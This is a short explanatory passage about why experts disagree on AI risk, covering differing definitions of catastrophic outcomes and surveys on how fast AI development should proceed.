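Part of the disagreement about AI risk is over which outcomes to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that people who estimate the chance of "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe, and that they make different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it is to align with human values and how institutions will respond. Respondents in 2016 could also judge for themselves how bad an outcome was, so two people who expected the same future could have given different answers because one thought it extremely bad and the other merely bad.

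Researchers who agree about the risk can also disagree about what to do. In a 2025 study of why experts disagree, Field asked participants when people should build artificial general intelligence, from never to as fast as possible, and compared people in different careers. In 2024, AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much to show how many people changed their minds between surveys. The 2016 survey had no question about pace, so nobody in 2017 could fairly have cited it for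 or against a slowdown.
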